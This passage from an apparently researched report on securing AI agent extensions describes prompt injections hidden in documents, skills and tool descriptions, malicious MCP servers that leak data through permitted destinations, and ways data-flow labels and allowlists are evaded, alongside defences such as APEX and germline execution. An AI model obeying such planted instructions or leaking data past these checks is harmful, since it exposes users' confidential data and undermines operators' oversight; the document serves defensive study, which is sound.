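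The first warning may also be incomplete. Cursor's notice originally listed version 2.1.313, and by 1 November it also listed 2.1.312, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cursor* (2026). In mid-November, Windows Forum's *Cursor Links Claude Code Extension Attack to Fireworks AI Breach* (2026) reported that Cursor had traced the attack to a breach at another company. An administrator who searched only for the first version on 29 October could have missed affected machines, so someone has to keep checking the notice and repeat the search when it changes.

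At half an hour per machine, searching 200 computers by hand would take 100 hours. Scripts can do most of the searching for known traces, but they won't find whatever the attacker added later through an open connection. If the attacker may have controlled a machine, erasing it and reinstalling everything often takes less work than proving it is clean. Reinstalling doesn't remove memories and settings that the agent's provider stores with the user's account, and restoring a backup made after the extension was installed can bring back what was erased.

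## Limiting and watching extensions in use

Cleaning up after a malicious extension takes much less work if the extension had little access. Limiting access also works even if nobody recognises the attack. An extension that cannot open the payroll folder cannot steal from it, whether its trigger is a date, a tenth use or an update.

Limits on access also help with honest extensions. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out that a skill with benign intent still expands what an agent can do with the user's privileges. An outsider who gets the agent to read an instruction can misuse that power. A reviewer should therefore limit an extension's access even after concluding that its author means well.

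### Limits that work without knowing the trigger

Under the principle of least privilege, an extension gets only the access its task needs. A contract summariser, for example, might be allowed to read one folder but not to connect to the network or start programs. The operating system or a container has to enforce these limits, because a script can ignore what its author declared. *SkillGuard* (2026) adapts Android's permissions to skills. Each skill declares the permissions it needs, and the agent software grants the approved ones and checks the skill's actions against them. *SkillScope* (2026) also checks whether the user's current task requires the action. A file-tidying skill could then delete files when the user asks for a clean-up, but not when the user asks for a list.

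Credentials need similar limits. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes how users of GitHub's MCP server gave it blanket access to their accounts. A malicious tool could then read private repositories and publish the contents in public ones. A key that can only read one repository prevents this. If each extension has its own key, an administrator can also revoke one without interrupting the others. Short-lived keys are less useful to a thief, but an extension that is still installed can use the next key it is given.

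MCP has slowly become stricter about credentials. Dhamsania (2026) notes in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that the protocol had no authorization framework when it launched in November 2024. The June 2025 version added a rule to stop malicious servers from obtaining keys meant for other services. But authorization remains optional, according to the NSA, so many servers may not use it.

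For network connections, the NSA recommends a filtering proxy, a program that handles all outgoing traffic and blocks addresses not on an approved list. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 91 working versions of an MCP tool, each with hidden code that stole data. An approved list would stop all 71 that sent the data to an attacker's own server but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted destination. Nor would it have stopped the postmark-mcp theft, because the blind copies went out through Postmark, which the server had to contact to do its job.

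Aun and colleagues found the same limit in MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts which files, programs and destinations a tool can use. In its stronger configurations, it blocked every direct transfer to an unlisted server. But a text-recognition tool that kept documents from earlier calls could add them to its next permitted request, and this worked in every trial. The researchers don't consider this a bug, because the defence controls where data goes, not which data is sent.

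Separate containers prevent one extension from reading another's files or memory, but the model can still pass text between them, as it did in the WhatsApp demonstration. The only way to prevent this is to run the extensions in separate agents.

Confirmation prompts make the most sense for actions that are hard to reverse, such as paying someone, deleting records or sending data outside the organisation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber agencies, says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise a prompt injection could cause the agent to decide that no approval is needed.

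Prompts attached to MCP tools also don't cover everything a skill can do. Meller (2026) points out in *From magic to malware* that a skill doesn't have to use MCP, because it can bundle a script or include an instruction for the agent to run a command. Meller writes for 1Password, which sells credential protection, but the point follows directly from the skill format.

### Why approving each call misses a sequence

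Suppose a payroll manager asks an agent to summarise a pay review. Someone has hidden an instruction in the document to send the summary to an outside consultant. The agent asks for approval at every step:

| Step | What the manager approves | Why it looks harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading the pay review | The manager asked for this |
| 2 | Summarising the text | The manager asked for this too |
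| 3 | Sending the consultant a message | The two exchange messages most days |

The manager could still stop the third step by reading the message, but a sentence such as "costs in the northern office will rise by 4%" looks like ordinary business news. It is confidential because of its source, which the prompt for the third step doesn't show. Reading each prompt more carefully would help only if the manager also remembered what the agent had read earlier.

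Checking every sequence of tool calls soon becomes impossible. A session with 50 calls contains 19,600 sequences of three calls, not necessarily consecutive. People also get tired of prompts, and *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists consent fatigue among 38 threats to MCP systems. For data theft across several tools, the paper recommends monitoring the flow of data, and it notes that ordinary network tools for preventing data loss often do not inspect MCP messages.

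### What a record of origin adds

Like the origin checks on stored instructions, data-flow tracking uses labels that pass to anything derived from the labelled data. But it restricts who may receive the data, not who may influence an action. Let ℓ(*x*) be the labels on item *x* and *c*(*d*) the labels that recipient *d* may receive. The rule that Aun and colleagues use is:

*x* may go to *d* only if ℓ(*x*) ⊆ *c*(*d*)

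In the payroll example, it works like this:

1. The pay review has the label {payroll}.
2. The summary inherits {payroll}.
3. The consultant may receive only {projects}. Since {payroll} is not a subset of {projects}, the software blocks the message and can tell the manager which file the text came from.

The software needs only the labels on the message, so it doesn't have to examine thousands of sequences.

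However, the rule would also block a message saying only that the pay review is finished, because the software cannot tell how much confidential information remains in a sentence. Somebody has to approve such exceptions, and if there are many, there will again be frequent approval prompts.

A malicious extension can also defeat the labels. Suppose the summariser secretly keeps a copy of the pay review. The next day, the manager asks it to summarise a press release for the consultant, and it adds the pay figures to the summary. The software labels the summary as public because the only input it recorded for that request was a public document.

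Aun and colleagues reproduced this kind of failure in CaMeL, a data-flow system from 2025. When a tool repeated a private email in its second reply, CaMeL labelled that reply as public and let it go to an untrusted recipient, although it blocked the researchers' attempt to send the email directly. The failure requires the organisation to have declared the tool free of side effects, but an organisation might well believe that of a malicious tool.

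Aun and colleagues propose "germline execution" to prevent hidden code in an extension from leaking confidential data. Each call starts from a clean copy of the extension that has never held user data. If a call involves recipients with different permissions, each recipient gets a separate copy containing only the data they may see. Hidden code can still run, but it has no data that the recipient isn't allowed to see.

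### How well these defences work

#### Hidden code in third-party servers

Aun and colleagues tested 51 attacks three times each, using MCP servers with hidden code. Every server had a valid signature and did its advertised job. The researchers planted decoy data and counted the runs in which any of it reached an unauthorized recipient.

| Defence | Runs that leaked, of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature and pinned publisher key | 114 (74.5%) |
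| The same, with data-flow labels | 108 (70.6%) |
| Labels, with limits on files and destinations | 51 (33.3%) |
| Labels and limits, with a new process for every call | 15 (9.8%) |
| A clean copy for every call, holding all its data | 9 (5.9%) |
| Separate clean copies for different recipients | 0 |

Labels alone apparently stopped none of the hidden code's leaks, since in six of the 114 runs the agent alone had passed on protected data. File and network limits were much more effective, reducing leaks in the dormant-code attacks from all 15 runs to 6. Starting a new process for every call prevented the remaining six, presumably by erasing whatever the code had stored. A restart would not disable a date trigger, but the code could then steal only the current call's data.

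The protection had little effect on normal use in these tests. All 99 honest steps succeeded under every defence. In 780 calls to four unmodified official MCP servers, the answers matched those of the unprotected servers except for the time of day. The typical delay per call rose from 1–18 milliseconds to 39–110 milliseconds.

The researchers wrote both the attacks and the defence, so attacks written by others may succeed more often. Even if the 51 attacks were a random sample, finding no leaks would be consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 6%. The method also requires someone to label the organisation's data and decide who may receive it. It does not prevent other harm, such as deleted files.

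An organisation also cannot make clean copies of a remote server, so the system gives the server's replies the strictest label that might apply. In one test, this blocked three public posts by an honest server, while ordinary labels blocked one.

Germline execution is also much better at preventing theft than at revealing it. It can raise an alarm when two copies behave differently, but it did so in only 12 of the 153 attack runs. It raised no alarms in the honest runs. An organisation could therefore be safe from theft attempts without learning that it had installed a malicious extension.

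#### Hidden instructions

*APEX* (2026) addresses attacks that persuade the agent to misuse its tools. Before the agent reads any outside text, the system turns the user's request into a contract listing the permitted actions and where each detail may come from. If the user asked only for a summary, the contract does not permit a message to a consultant, so the system refuses it. The system thus checks the outcome of a sequence without labelling every item along the way.

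The APEX paper compares APEX with 13 other defences, using the same model throughout. In the AgentDojo tests, attackers plant instructions in the output of ordinary tools. In ASB, they also add their own tools, which is closer to a malicious extension.

| Defence | AgentDojo: honest tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that worked | ASB: honest tasks completed | ASB: attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
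| None | 88.7% | 17.0% | 88.2% | 59.8% |
| CaMeL, data-flow labels | 76.3% | 1.1% | 88.2% | 13.8% |
| Progent, rules for tool calls | 87.6% | 0.6% | 52.9% | 14.3% |
| APEX | 86.6% | 0% | 90.2% | 0% |

CaMeL and Progent did well on AgentDojo but let through about one attack in seven when the attacker supplied tools. A good AgentDojo score is therefore weak evidence of how well a defense handles malicious extensions.

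APEX also did well on tests designed for extensions. On MCPTox, which uses poisoned tools and tool descriptions, it cut the attack success rate from 36.2% to zero, while the completion rate for legitimate tasks fell from 69.2% to 66.7%. On SkillInject, which hides instructions in skills, the attack success rate fell from 28.9% to 0.6% and the completion rate from 82.2% to 81.1%.

The researchers configured the competing systems themselves, which may have favoured APEX. APEX covers only actions that pass through registered tools, so a script that opens its own network connection is outside its guarantee. Restricting such a script requires a container or something like germline execution. APEX also can't fully handle a request such as "carry out the to-do list in this email", because the user has left the decisions to outside text.

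#### Lost work and delay

Stricter data-flow control can block far more honest tasks. *SPA* (2026) has the agent plan its actions first, and only four of 949 attack runs on AgentDojo then succeeded. Adding data-flow rules stopped those four but reduced completed honest tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. The rules ended about 53% of trials, usually because a plan passed one tool's untrusted output to a tool that required trusted input. An ordinary example would be paying a bill with the account number from an email. Few organisations would give up nearly half of an agent's useful work to prevent four attacks in 949, though a bank might do so for payments.

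Asking the model to be careful is not a good substitute. In *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (2026), most attacks still worked when the model was told to distrust changed files, and the pass rate on legitimate tasks fell by 30.4 percentage points.

A better approach is to let the agent try again after a refusal. *SecureClaw* (2026) found that this raised the share of work completed by 16.0 percentage points on ASB and by 26.7 on another test, without letting more attacks through. *APPA* (2026), which also combines data-flow rules with recovery, reports no successful attacks, compared with 30.0% to 39.5% against matched control versions.

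SecureClaw's policy checks add a minor delay compared with the model's own response time. The checks took 149 milliseconds on average, or about seven and a half seconds over 50 calls, while each model response typically takes between half a second and two seconds.

### Scanning first or isolation first

People who put scanning first have a strong argument that it protects more users. A marketplace can scan an extension once and protect everyone who would have installed it, including people who never open a settings page. For example, the registries removed every malicious skill that Liu and colleagues reported. Isolating an extension protects one user but leaves the extension available to others. A review can also catch schemes that isolation would allow, such as an advice extension that recommends whatever pays its publisher the most.

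Isolation does not depend on recognising an attack, and it still works after an update. Aun and colleagues tested 52 signed server versions with hidden code. A static scan flagged only one of them after obfuscation, and a three-call test with decoy data flagged 28. Stronger scanners would probably have caught more, judging by the MalSkillBench results.

The main objection to isolation is the number of decisions it requires. Setting file access, network destinations, credentials and confirmation rules for each of 30 extensions takes 120 decisions. At five minutes each, one administrator would need ten hours. If 200 employees each did this for themselves, it would take 2,000 hours, and many would probably allow everything to get on with their work. Isolation therefore depends on an administrator or the product's maker choosing sensible defaults.

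The dispute is partly about who should act, because a marketplace cannot confine a program on somebody else's computer and an organisation cannot scan a million skills. Meller therefore advises registries to scan and makers of agent software to block shell commands by default. For delayed attacks, an organisation should probably prioritise isolation, because a scan may run before there is anything to find.

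Using both scanning and isolation is better than using either alone. If scanning misses 10% of attacks, isolation fails against 10%, and the failures are independent, only 1% get past both. The true figure is probably higher, because an attacker patient enough to get past a scanner may also take care to send stolen data through a permitted service.

### What official guidance asks for

Government guidance mostly recommends limits. CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, announced the six agencies' joint guidance on 1 May 2026. The guidance recommends an approved list of tools and versions, minimal privileges, short-lived credentials, isolation of high-risk agents, and logs of which tools an agent used and what it retrieved. It also warns against checking permissions only at start-up, since an attacker can exploit an old approval.

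The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that reads company mail would probably go against this advice. The agencies recommend human approval for outgoing network connections where an error would have serious consequences. Approving every connection would soon lead to consent fatigue, so it is more practical to have a proxy allow connections to known destinations and a person decide about new ones.

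The NSA's guidance, also from May 2026, is more specific about MCP. It recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data, running servers locally for private data, and logging every call with its exact parameters.

The *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), version 0.5 from June, is published by OWASP, a non-profit that lists common software risks. It rates excessive privileges and weak isolation as high risks and poor scanning as a medium one. It recommends a declared list of permissions, separate credentials for each skill, named network domains, and containers by default. It still recommends scanning at publication and installation, and states that no single control is enough. OWASP's *MCP Top 10*, still in beta, includes exposed credentials, permissions that grow over time, missing audit records, and data shared too widely between tasks.

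### What products enforce by default

All of this is advice, and widely used products enforce much less unless somebody changes their settings.

| Product or protocol | Default | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | No required isolation for local servers | April 2026 |
| Skills on Anthropic's API | A managed environment | April 2026 |
| Claude Code | File and network isolation available but switched off | April 2026 |
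| Claude Code plugins | The user's full permissions after one consent at installation | August 2026 |
| Codex | One sandbox for the session, shared by all plugins | 2026 |
| OpenClaw | Full access to the computer in the main session | June 2026 |

The April entries come from Li and colleagues, the plugin entry from Red Hat, and the OpenClaw entry from the OWASP skills list, which quotes OpenClaw's documentation. OpenClaw can run tools in a container, but OWASP says most users never set this up.

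A single approval can also cover more than the user expects. Red Hat reports that Pluto Security found a flaw in Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace. The plugin passed text from a project folder to the model through a trusted channel, so someone who planted a file in the folder could make the agent leak secrets. Anthropic closed the report on the grounds that the product was working as designed, since the user had already agreed to trust the folder. An organisation that wants stricter limits has to set them itself, preferably through central settings that employees and extensions cannot change.
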